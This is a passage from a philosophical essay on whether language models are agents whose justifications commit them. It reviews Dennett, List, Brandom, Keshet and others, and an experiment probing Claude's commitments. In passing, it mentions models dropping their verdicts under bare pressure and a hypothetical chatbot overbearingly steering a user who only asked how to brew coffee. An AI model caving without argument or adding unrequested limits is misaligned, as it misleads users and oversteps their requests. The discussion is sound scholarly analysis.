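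### Evidence or definition

List keeps most of Dennett's method but rejects his definition of agency. He argues that if we can best explain a system by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, but being an agent doesn't consist in being explainable this way. Similarly, a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive, but being able to drive doesn't consist in holding a licence. Physicists also accept that gravity exists because it explains so much, without thinking that gravity is just the success of the explanation.

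Dennett's and List's positions differ on Block's machine, which looks up each of its replies in a giant table. The intentional stance would predict the machine's conversation about as well as a person's, so Dennett's wording makes it hard to deny that the machine has beliefs. List can say that the conversation was good evidence of agency until someone opened the machine and found the table. But he then has to explain what capacity the conversation was evidence of. He defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs and desires, where beliefs represent how things are and desires represent how they are to be. This definition makes evidence from inside a model relevant, and he cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and times.

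Intentional agency is the first of List's three conditions for free will:

- **Intentional agency:** the system can act towards goals on the basis of its beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

Of List's three conditions, intentional agency is the only one a system must meet to be an agent. An agent needs the other two to have free will, although List thinks that any explanation in terms of goals already assumes that the agent had options. He thinks a system running on deterministic hardware can still have options, because they depend on whether more than one action is possible given the system's high-level state, such as its beliefs and goals, rather than the state of every circuit.

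The test for causal control can be applied directly to verdicts. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other similar circumstances. For example, someone's intention to vote yes makes the difference to her raising her hand, because she would not have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention if she had been sitting in a different chair. Suppose a model in the tea experiment represented the man as having pressed his girlfriend. It presumably did so in both versions of his post, but most of the models blamed him only when he insisted on his innocence. Unless his insistence makes the circumstances relevantly different, that representation fails the second condition.

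List also has an answer to Dung's point about prompting. He compares a system that waits for prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

### From answering a question to having goals

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They begin with what any user can observe. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. They add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things has beliefs. They also hold that answering is a speech act, that speech acts are actions, and that anything that acts has intentions and therefore goals.

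Millière and Buckner place this argument close to interpretationism, because it supports ascribing mental states without looking at the mechanism. But Cappelen and Dever, like List, treat behaviour as evidence. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, despite the bare possibility that he is innocent. They think Block's machine is a bare possibility of the same kind.

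Many people will object to the opening observation. They might say that ChatGPT produces text that answers the question but doesn't itself answer anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and put their success rate at well over 99%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, didn't fool people for long. A vice-president who didn't know they were typing to a chatbot called the exchange ridiculous after four replies.

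But people built up this record when almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Someone who identifies gold by its colour will usually be right until they come across pyrite. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this worry and point out that people readily ascribe minds to fictional creatures with bodies quite unlike ours. Most of those creatures talk, though, so the example doesn't show whether people are detecting minds or fluent speech.

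Other critics name something that models lack and claim that agency, belief or assertion requires it. Cappelen and Dever call this the Game of Lacks, and they have two main replies. One is that the missing feature isn't needed, because people or animals manage without it. For example, Bender and Koller tie communication to noticing what other people are attending to and guessing what they mean. Cappelen and Dever answer that if some animals use language, it isn't obvious that those animals can do this.

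The other reply is that the feature is needed but models have it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. A critic might say that a model can't have aims because it didn't evolve and nobody designed its final settings. Cappelen and Dever argue that training can do the work of evolution, since settings that score well carry over to the next round and those that score badly fade. To the complaint that such goals are merely trained in, they reply that children get many of their goals from their parents. (They answer the charge that a model's words have only borrowed meaning in a similar spirit.)

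They also argue that when a sceptic says some behaviour has a requirement, strong evidence of the behaviour is a reason to think the requirement is met. Suppose a detective has a strong case that Smith shot Jones, and a sceptic points out that the murderer must have owned a gun. Unless there is good evidence that Smith had no gun, the detective should conclude that he had one. Likewise, if answering questions requires goals and ChatGPT answers questions, then it has goals.

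The trouble is that a tight link also transmits doubt. If answering (A) strictly requires goals (G), then

P(A) ≤ P(G)

Suppose someone has independent grounds for thinking a chatbot is only 30% likely to have goals. They can then be at most 30% confident that it answers questions in a sense that requires goals. ChatGPT certainly answers questions in the weaker sense that a pocket calculator does, but that doesn't show that it has goals. The argument depends on the stronger sense, and it is much less clear that a user can simply observe a chatbot answering questions in that sense.

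### Agents with memory and plans

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether things can go well or badly for an AI, and they begin with whether any AI has beliefs and desires. Their best candidates are a different kind of system, language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a written backstory and a growing file of memories. The program prompts the language model to pick out the important memories, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One character's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions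 into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal, little connects these conversations or explains why the party gradually took shape.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that interpretationists and many other philosophers should accept that the character has beliefs and desires. Some philosophers think that a desire is a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true, and the character has that disposition. Representationalists require internal items that have content and cause behaviour. The character's memory file contains English sentences about the town and the party, and these sentences affect what the character does. So a realist who rejects Dennett's definition could reach the same conclusion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini allow that a few theories could still exclude language agents, such as those that tie desire to felt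 pleasure or model belief closely on human psychology.

The representationalist argument is weaker than it looks, because the sentences in the file have no effect until the language model processes them. Anyone who doubts that the model understands its prompts has the same reason to doubt that the file contains the character's beliefs. Since the programmers wrote the party into the backstory, Butlin would probably also deny that the character desires the party.

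### Only one kind of action

Frankish deliberately chooses the theory of mind most generous to language models, yet he attributes far less agency to them than Cappelen and Dever do. He accepts that we can ascribe millions of beliefs to a chatbot. But intentional actions also require desires, and people talk because they want to inform, warn, persuade or comfort someone. When we take the intentional stance, we ascribe the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and a chatbot has no need that it could meet by telling someone about Balzac.

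Frankish therefore ascribes to ChatGPT a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed this was a good move. Frankish counts its outputs as intentional actions, but only as moves in the game, not as assertions, advice or warnings. By the same reasoning, Claude made a suitable move in the conversation about tea but didn't blame anyone.

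We can't explain people's behaviour by saying that they too are only playing the chat game, because what they say is connected with much else that they do. Someone who says that the party is on Friday also buys the food and clears the living room, and we have to attribute more desires to them to explain all of this. Frankish concedes that if we looked only at people's words, the chat game explanation might predict them just as well.

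This reply works less well against language agents, because the Smallville character's words are also connected with what it does, if only in a simulated town. Frankish could say that its plans are further moves in the chat game, played under an instruction to portray someone who is giving a party. But to predict those moves, we would still have to ask what would help the party happen, so ascribing the goal helps us predict what the character does under either description. He could also insist that the character has no needs, but if ascribing the goal lets us predict so much, it is hard to see why that should matter by the predictive test.

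### What reason-giving adds

Great apes plausibly meet all three of List's conditions, but they don't justify what they do. If apes are agents, agency in general doesn't require giving reasons. This counts against the broadest version of the link view, but not against Bonnay and Enguehard's opening claim, which was about moral agency. List also treats moral agency separately, because it requires a capacity for moral thought that non-human animals largely lack.

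The argument from animals doesn't show that a bare verdict is enough to attribute agency, either. An ape hunts, hides food and avoids rivals, so an observer has plenty to interpret even if the ape explains nothing. A chatbot that only answered "at fault" or "no one at fault" would give an observer far less to interpret.

A justification adds, among other things, more behaviour to interpret. When Hooker's robot left the dishes unwashed, it might only have been broken, but its explanation gave its owner a claim about rust that she could test. Cappelen and Dever likewise think that the case for attributing actions to a system is stronger if it also has reasons, and that the case for attributing reasons is stronger if it also says things. On this approach, the robot's explanation has no special authority, and the owner should set it aside if another interpretation fits the robot's conduct better.

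Reason-giving can also belong to a higher grade of agency, which Frankish explains in terms of "superbeliefs". These are commitments to treat something as a premise in conscious reasoning, and he thinks people have them in addition to basic beliefs of the kind animals have. Suppose a woman has accepted that she should avoid monosodium glutamate. When she learns that a brand of crackers contains it, she concludes that she shouldn't eat them, and doesn't. Unlike a cat, she has a reason that regulates what she does and that she could have stated beforehand.

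Frankish denies that chatbots reach this grade, because they do nothing with their conclusions beyond producing more text. He adds that people choose their premises and goals with the help of more basic abilities that they share with animals but that chatbots don't have. A Smallville character also lacks an animal's needs, but it comes closer in one respect, because the program saves the model's conclusions and uses them in later planning. A sentence written on Monday can therefore change what the character does on Tuesday.

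## The view that giving reasons means taking on commitments

Frankish's superbeliefs are commitments that people make to themselves, so the woman who avoids monosodium glutamate can change her mind without owing anyone an explanation. The philosopher Robert Brandom is interested in commitments to other people. On his account, giving a reason is a public act, and the speaker has to answer for it afterwards. Whether Claude gave a reason for blaming the man in the tea story would then depend on whether anyone could hold Claude to what it wrote.

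### Keeping score

Brandom describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the players keep score of one another. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* sets out the rules before applying them to a model. A speaker who asserts something commits herself to it, and her listeners judge whether she is entitled to it, meaning that she has the standing to assert it. Someone who passes on a rumour as fact is committed to it but probably not entitled to it. If two of a speaker's commitments are incompatible, she can't be entitled to both. She then has to defend one or withdraw it, and whichever she does binds her from then on.

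A speaker's commitments in making a claim depend on what follows from it, what would support it and what it rules out. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) uses Brandom's example of someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper. She ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made wholly of aluminium. She can still say that it is made wholly of aluminium too, even though no object can be both, but she would be wrong to do so.

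Background beliefs also affect what a claim supports. Redness suggests that a raspberry is ripe, but a red blackberry isn't ripe yet. Suppose Ana and Ben are picking berries from a bush that Ana takes for a raspberry and Ben recognises as a blackberry. Each keeps score of what Ana is committed to.

| Move | Ana's score for herself | Ben's score for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says that the berry is red. | "Red", and therefore "ripe" | "Red", and therefore "unripe" |
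| Ana says that the berry is ripe. | No change | "Red", "unripe" and "ripe"; she can't be entitled to the last two together |
| Ben shows her the label on the bush, and she accepts that it is a blackberry. | "Red", "blackberry", "unripe" and "ripe"; she has lost her entitlement to "ripe" | The same |
| Ana takes back "ripe". | "Red", "blackberry" and "unripe"; the conflict is gone | The same |

*What Ana is committed to after each move.*

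Ana could instead have defended her claim by pointing out that the berry came away hollow, as raspberries do and blackberries don't. Ben would then have had to answer her. But she can't agree that the bush is a blackberry and keep offering people the berry as ripe.

After the first move, Ben counts Ana as committed to the claim that the berry is unripe, although she would deny it. Brandom distinguishes the commitments a speaker acknowledges from those that follow from what she has said, whether or not she notices. Other people can often spot the second kind more easily than she can, and Brandom holds that nobody could play this game alone.

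### What a binding justification adds

On the link view, a verdict and its justification have to match. Brandom's account adds that the justification has to commit the person who gives it. Suppose a debating coach tells a student to argue that zoos should close. She meets the conditions of fit, movement and recoverability, because her reasons support her conclusion, she gives ground when her opponents make a good point, and anyone could work out her position from her reasons alone. But she isn't committed to that position outside the debate, so she wouldn't be going back on her word if she visited a zoo the next day. A correlation between her verdicts and justifications, however strong, therefore won't distinguish her speech from that of someone who means it.

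If Claude's remark about paternalism were binding, Claude would have to say something similar about a woman who hides her husband's cigarettes, or explain why her case is different.

Brandom's requirement also differs from Davidson's because it concerns what happens after a speaker gives a reason, rather than what caused the judgment. Suppose a manager sacks someone he dislikes and cites her lateness. This is a rationalisation, but his staff can still hold him to it when his favourite employee turns up late. On Brandom's view, a model's explanation could count as giving a reason even if something else produced the verdict, but the model would still have to answer for the explanation later.

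Two papers apply Brandom's theory of meaning to language models and reach different conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) recommends the theory for models because it explains meaning by inferences and norms rather than by representation of the world. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses the same theory to exclude models from the game of giving and asking for reasons, because they only generate candidate moves and people determine what those moves are worth. These positions are compatible, since a sentence can have implications without anyone being committed to it. For example, a reader can work out the implications of a proverb drawn at random from a book, even though nobody has committed to it by drawing it.

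Sparrow and Flenady go further and conclude that AI outputs lack conceptual content altogether. They compare them to a parrot in one of Brandom's examples, which is trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. People can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they might from an instrument, but they can't ask the parrot to defend it. The comparison doesn't support their conclusion, because ChatGPT, as they acknowledge, can sometimes go on to say that the red thing isn't green, which the parrot can't do. They reply that ChatGPT can't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to stop. Their case therefore rests more on action and responsibility than on a failure to draw inferences.

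### Muhammad's test of Claude

In November 2025, Muhammad tried to keep score on Claude Sonnet. He first asked it for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read the answer as undertaking four commitments:

- Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
- AI companions can provide "genuine comfort" and help isolated or socially anxious people.
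- They carry real risks, including dependency, social withdrawal, exploitation and loss of privacy.
- A ban would therefore be disproportionate, and targeted regulation is the right response.

The second prompt asked Claude to reconsider its answer using the terms "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Brandom thinks that changing vocabulary can change a speaker's commitments, because loaded words license conclusions that neutral ones don't. Claude accepted that dependency could harm people's ability to form real relationships and that companies could exploit loneliness for profit. It still opposed a ban, arguing by analogy that we regulate social media, gaming and dating apps rather than ban them.

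Muhammad objects that Claude didn't revise its premise about free choice. If companies shape people's choices by exploiting their loneliness, an appeal to free choice no longer supports the conclusion as it did. The analogy doesn't explain why this kind of exploitation calls for regulation rather than prohibition. This criticism is persuasive. Claude was right not to reverse its verdict just because the wording had become more emotive, but it had accepted the claims that the new wording expressed and didn't consider what followed from them.

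In the third prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show that AI companions significantly increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health, and asked whether this conflicted with Claude's claim about comfort. Claude answered that such findings would create "significant tension" with what it had said, and that prohibition would become more defensible if the harms were severe and widespread. It then asked whether the harms were concentrated among vulnerable people, whether better design could reduce them and whether a ban would create black markets. It never plainly said that its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her commitments but did not fully revise its own.

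This part of the test is less convincing, because Claude had only Muhammad's word for the studies. If someone asks a doctor to suppose that a drug causes strokes, she will say that she would stop prescribing it, not that she has stopped. Brandom's rules support her caution, since she isn't entitled to assert the finding. Muhammad says he objects only to the way hedging let Claude describe the defeat of its claim without accepting the evidence that defeats it. But anyone reasoning from a supposition does this.

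The claim about comfort might also be consistent with the studies. A drink can comfort someone on a bad evening even if drinkers become more isolated on average. Muhammad thinks Claude implied that AI companions do some users good overall, which is a stronger claim than "genuine comfort" requires.

Muhammad also stopped questioning Claude when a scorekeeper would have continued. If Ana had said only that the label created some tension with her view, Ben would have asked her whether the berry was ripe. Muhammad could have used a fourth prompt to ask Claude directly whether it withdrew its claim. The test was also a single exchange, interpreted by one author, so another run might have come out differently. Muhammad accepts that the test is narrow and that many people would have answered as Claude did.

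A better test would use a real finding, get a clear retraction from Claude and then, several turns later, ask it whether a lonely friend should try an AI companion. If Claude recommended one for the comfort it gives and didn't mention the finding, the retraction would not have constrained its later advice.

### Responding to norms and owning them

A distinction in Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* would explain Muhammad's result. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its behaviour to fit norms, for example by correcting itself when a user points out a mistake. A norm-responsible agent also recognises that the norms bind it, treats its claims as its own commitments and can be accountable for them. Leighton thinks language models are norm-sensitive but not at all norm-responsible. He calls their outputs "commitment-apt", meaning they can function as commitments in a conversation, but holds that the actual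 commitments belong to the people who build, deploy and use the models.

Leighton gives the example of a user who tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. The model agrees and apologises, because the people who rated its answers during training preferred answers that admitted errors. If the user starts a new conversation and asks again, the model may repeat the mistake. Leighton takes this to show that the model did not really revise its answer.

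However, a man with severe memory loss might also accept the correction today and repeat the mistake tomorrow. His acceptance is still genuine if, while he remembers the correction, he stops relying on the false claim and corrects whatever he had inferred from it. A model that repeats the mistake in a new conversation could therefore still have commitments, though they would be short-lived.

Many chatbots can now save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in another. Leighton replies that retrieving a note doesn't make it the model's own. He thinks the same is true of reasoning traces, since a model may reason its way to one answer, then reach the opposite answer in a new conversation, with no pressure to reconcile them. To be norm-responsible, he says, it would have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says later and take responsibility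 for resolving conflicts between the two.

Researchers could test at least part of this by putting two incompatible verdicts in a model's saved notes, giving it a task for which the conflict matters, and checking whether it identifies and resolves the conflict without being asked. But it isn't clear that Leighton would count success as evidence of agency. He limits his claim to current kinds of model, yet he also says that better training won't make them agents, because the difference between a tool and an agent is conceptual. His main argument about reasoning traces is that writing one is still next-token prediction. This comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since a system that predicts tokens might also keep track of its commitments.

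### Moral claims between equals

Monti finds another obstacle, unrelated to memory. In Habermas's theory, moral agency is closely connected to language because people become responsible for their actions by learning to exchange reasons with others. A competent speaker claims that what she says is true, that it is right by norms she shares with her listeners, and that she is sincere. Listeners can challenge any of these claims. Suppose a friend tells the man in the tea story that he was overbearing. The friend is claiming that the man did press his girlfriend, that partners shouldn't treat each other like that, and that this is the friend's sincere opinion.

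According to Monti, each kind of claim depends on a relation that chatbots lack. They have no experience of the world to check facts against, no place among the people whose norms are at issue, and no inner states to be sincere about. Moral argument is also a joint effort to reach agreement, in which each side can be convinced. A chatbot might convince a user, but Monti denies that it can be convinced in return, whatever it writes. He adds that if its developers forbid it to use certain words, it can't contest the rule and revise it.

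Some of this is doubtful. Claude learned about the quarrel from the man's own account, as a friend might have. People who ascribe beliefs on Dennett's grounds would say that a model does have states to be sincere about. A model can also write an objection to a rule, though it can't change the rule.

The point about shared norms is harder to answer. The man can point out that his friend treats his own wife the same way, and the friend then has to admit it or explain the difference. Claude has no partner, but it can be overbearing with its users. If it keeps steering an adult away from a second cup of coffee when she has only asked how to brew it, she can quote its verdict on the man and ask why her case is different. She would then be trying to hold Claude to its word, and she would need only the text of the earlier verdict.

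### When the conversation ends

Suppose the man accepts Claude's verdict, apologises to his girlfriend and later decides that the verdict was unfair. If a friend had given the verdict, the man could complain, and the friend might lose his trust or have to make it up to him. He can close the conversation with Claude, but it is hard to see how anything he did would leave Claude worse off.

The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that before language models, anything that could give reasons could also be held responsible, so nobody had to ask whether the two went together. One commenter replies that models can't make amends or pay penalties, and that they have no ongoing existence as a coherent thing. (It is a further question whether the bearer of a commitment would be the network, the product or the character that users talk to.)

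Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, build a similar point into their definition of assertion. To assert something, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think models trained for correctness may meet the first condition but fail the second. When nobody can sanction the source, the reader bears the consequences of a bad claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how this happens with overclaiming, where a text presents a result as more certain than the evidence allows. Readers may use the result as a premise in their own reasoning, and the source is never held responsible for the errors that follow.

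Sparrow and Flenady note that people who make bad claims face sanctions such as criticism, shame, exclusion from later discussions and punishment for malpractice. They argue that a machine can't be a proper target of punishment, because we can make sense of remorse and suffering only in beings with expressive faces and bodies. Since they also think that asserting something requires being responsible for it, they conclude that machines can't assert anything. A person has to vouch for a machine's output and can't pass that responsibility back to the machine when someone disputes it.

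Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, reasons in the opposite direction. He imagines a home assistant that tells its user a film starts at 8 pm, but that is the time in Hong Kong, and the user is in Amsterdam. The assistant apologises and promises to be more careful. A promise is owed to a particular person, and Löhr argues that we can't make sense of such exchanges without attributing the commitment to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility, and he prefers the second. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) proposes a compromise that treats chatbots as "proto-assertors".

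Löhr relies heavily on the fact that we have no other words for what chatbots do. But drivers also say that their satnav told them to turn left, and they don't think it owes them an apology if the road is closed. *Beyond Bullshit* argues that chatbots' apologies are always rote, because they can't serve the purpose of an apology.

### Commitments that nobody enforces

Many human commitments go unenforced, so it may seem unfair to require that models be subject to sanctions. A woman who gives a tourist wrong directions is still committed to what she said, even though she will probably never see him again. The son in Bonnay and Enguehard's scenario is still committed to visiting his mother's grave, as he promised her, even though she can't complain if he doesn't. To the related objection that people would fail his test too, Muhammad replies that human failures are lapses within a practice that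 can later repair them. The tourist could come back and find the woman, and the son's sister could remind him of his promise.

A harder case is a dying man who names his attacker. Nobody will be able to sanction him an hour later, but he is plainly making an assertion, and common-law courts have traditionally accepted such statements as evidence. So even if sanctions matter, a speaker can make a particular assertion without being open to sanction for it. A defender of the requirement can say at most that a speaker must be the kind of being that people can sanction. The dying man was, and other people had held him to his word all his life.

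Some sanctions apply to models, at least in a thin sense. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* observes that people who shirk responsibility for mistakes in their reasoning lose their standing as competent and trustworthy. Users can stop trusting a model too, and its developer can retrain or replace it. But people also stop trusting a faulty thermometer, and recalibrating it doesn't mean holding it to a commitment. A person can dispute her loss of standing, or admit the mistake and regain trust. A model can do something similar during the conversation, or later if the user returns with a transcript.

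Brandom's favourite comparison, with the common law, suggests that a record kept by others could meet part of what he requires. As Sparrow and Flenady explain, a judge who departs from precedent has to justify the departure to later judges, who may reject her decision. If they do, the penalty is that the ruling loses its authority. The judge may have retired by then, and she needn't suffer or even remember the case, because the court has kept the record. By this standard, scorekeeping doesn't require the punishment and remorse that Sparrow and Flenady emphasise. A developer could keep a similar record of a model's verdicts and retractions. Whenever a new answer conflicted with an old one, the model would have to explain how the cases differ or retract the old answer.

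Leighton would say that such a model was still only responding to norms. A more immediate problem is that models may withdraw claims for the wrong reasons, as Kim and Flanigan's often did when pressed without an argument. A judge who overruled herself whenever someone insisted would not be keeping track of what she was entitled to say, even if the court's records were complete. If Claude took back its verdict on the man as soon as he complained, and would have done so whatever he said, the withdrawal would give him no reason to think the verdict had been unfair.

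## The view that no output can show agency

Even a complete record of Claude's verdicts and retractions would only be a collection of outputs. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models aren't responsible for what they write, however good their moral reasoning looks. He accepts that people can judge the outputs right or wrong, but he thinks that responsibility for them stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. His argument runs as follows:

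1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that bears commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity for self-attributed action, meaning that the agent can take what it does as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have neither capacity, so they lack free will in this sense.
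5. Transformers are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

We can blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, because the lie expresses a commitment to a course of action, but we don't blame someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. A woman who intends to keep a promise understands what she is committed to, can tell whether she has kept it, and can own up if she hasn't. For Keshet, the woman's free will depends on her acting for reasons, controlling what she does and regarding it as hers, not on her choice being undetermined. People could dispute any of this, but the argument depends most on its fourth premise.

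### Thermometers and thoughts

Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something. If a woman thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. The woman's thought has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her. The reading has only derived intentionality because its meaning comes from the people who design and use thermometers. If Keshet is right, Claude's word "paternalistic" also had only derived intentionality when it was applied to the man in the tea story.

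Keshet relies on two older arguments to put models in the same class as thermometers. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding them. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for a system that connects them only to other symbols, which is like learning a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Keshet thinks models that also process images or sound are not much better off, citing studies in which text dominated these models' output and the models underused the other inputs.

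Keshet adds that sampling plays no part in training, and that the training objective captures statistical regularities rather than meaning or truth. This is true of pretraining but not of later training. Barandiaran and Almendros, who also deny that models are agents, note in *Transforming Agency* (2024) that later training scores answers the model wrote itself, and sometimes each step of its reasoning. Some training therefore does use the model's own output and reward correct reasoning. Keshet could reply that somebody else still decides what is correct, but that would be a different objection.

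In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use ambiguity to argue for a similar position. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but most people would still say that her statement was false, so what she meant must help to determine what she said. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could have meant something else. They allow that people can still learn true things from a model's output.

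Cappelen and Dever argued in the opposite direction, from the fact that ChatGPT answers questions to the conclusion that it has intentions. Which argument is better depends on whether there are independent grounds for denying that models have intentions. One ground Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer is that training aims throughout at predicting tokens, so any beliefs a model has would be about correlations between tokens. But natural selection shaped human brains for leaving descendants, and people still have beliefs about other things, such as bats.

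### Sampling and deliberation

After a model computes the probabilities for the next token, the surrounding software picks one. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random from the few most probable or from the smallest group whose combined probability passes a set threshold. A temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. Keshet denies that the resulting variety is a kind of choice, because randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author.

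Keshet is right that random sampling isn't choice. If a judge decided a case by tossing a coin, the coin would not have chosen the verdict. But this doesn't count against agency either. Keshet would say the same about the output of software that always takes the most probable token, which involves no randomness. List's defence of free will in machines doesn't rely on sampling, since it works on fully deterministic hardware. Keshet's own account bases free will on reasons and ownership, so he still has to show that models lack those.

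Reasoning models write intermediate steps, and some systems generate several solutions and keep the most common one. Keshet argues that the system doesn't understand the alternatives as competing reasons or endorse one of them. This is persuasive when software only counts the answers, but less so when a single trace contains an objection to the original answer and then a different answer. Next-token prediction produced both the objection and the new answer, but the objection may still have caused the change, and finding out takes experiments.

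### Keshet's replies to his critics

Keshet considers four objections in an appendix. He replies to Dennett's followers that the intentional stance helps us predict a system but doesn't show that its states mean anything to it. He states the disagreement fairly, but an interpretationist will ask what fact, beyond the stance's success at prediction, would make the states mean something to the system.

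Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so anything with the right organisation would have a mind, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful for it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output. They can deny that Block's machine has a mind, because a lookup table has the wrong organisation. Keshet also says that functional organisation is insufficient without intrinsic meaning and authorship. This assumes that intrinsic meaning and authorship are something more than functional organisation, which functionalists deny.

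Compatibilists think that an action can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as it came about in the right way. Keshet agrees, but says that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, rather than control that responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's test for such control doesn't support this contrast, because a statistical mechanism could pass or fail it. Many models gave way to pressure alone in Kim and Flanigan's experiment, which is better evidence against their agency than their use of statistics.

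The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Here he uses outputs as evidence that commitment is missing, which makes it hard to maintain that outputs could never be evidence that it is present. Let A be the claim that a model bears commitments, and C the finding that what it writes about promises is consistent. Then

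P(A) = P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | not C) P(not C)

The probability of A before the test is an average of its probabilities after the two possible results. So if inconsistency would lower it and both results are possible, consistency must raise it. Keshet could say that it would rise very little, because a model might write consistently by imitating consistent people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. Consistency may therefore be weak evidence, but weak evidence can add up, especially if the test cases are new.

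Inconsistency is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that when people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's Ark. We conclude that they weren't checking the question, not that they know nothing about the story. Likewise, a model can make one mistake about promises and still be generally able to keep track of them, though mistakes across many different cases would be much stronger evidence that it can't.

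### Does the mechanism settle the matter?

Keshet says that input-output mappings learned from data "fully" characterise how models work. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this style of argument even though they share his doubts about agency. They note that we can also describe a human being as a collection of dumb probabilistic processes at the level of neurons. If that description doesn't rule out agency in people, the corresponding description of a model doesn't rule it out either. They think we should look at how the small processes fit together and what the whole can do.

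*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that calling a model just a next-token predictor requires a reason to stop at that level of description. Someone who wants the most basic description could say that a model just crunches numbers and doesn't predict tokens at all. Most people would find that too reductive, because the numbers are organised around a task. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, regrets having written sentences that readers could take to mean that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors and therefore can't have beliefs.

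The opposite mistake is to infer that a machine works like a person because it performs like one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls this the "ascription fallacy". A calculator and a schoolchild both get 56 for seven times eight, but only the child could have done it by remembering a rhyme. The reply to Keshet therefore shows only that his description of the mechanism leaves the question open.

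Searle's argument is also less secure when applied to a model as large as GPT-3. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. The argument depends on our finding it absurd that such a process could involve understanding. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that a person doing GPT-3's calculations by hand, for 40 hours a week, would need around 500 million years to summarise one short essay. They doubt that we can trust our intuitions about a man in a room when the real process is so much larger. This doesn't show that the larger process involves understanding.

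Keshet faces a further difficulty because he takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality consists in but allows that something physical may produce it. If a brain can produce it, he needs to say which feature of a brain does so and show that transformers lack that feature.

### What a bacterium has

Barandiaran and Almendros do name the features they think are missing. Their three conditions for autonomous agency fit a bacterium that swims towards sugar:

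- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself and marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism builds its own parts, including the membrane around it.
- **Normativity:** its own survival sets standards for what it does. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of what happens between it and its surroundings. The bacterium swims up the gradient rather than drifting there.

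This clarifies the idea that something can matter to a system itself. The same conditions explain why a patient hasn't acted when a nurse turns her over in bed, even if being turned is good for the patient.

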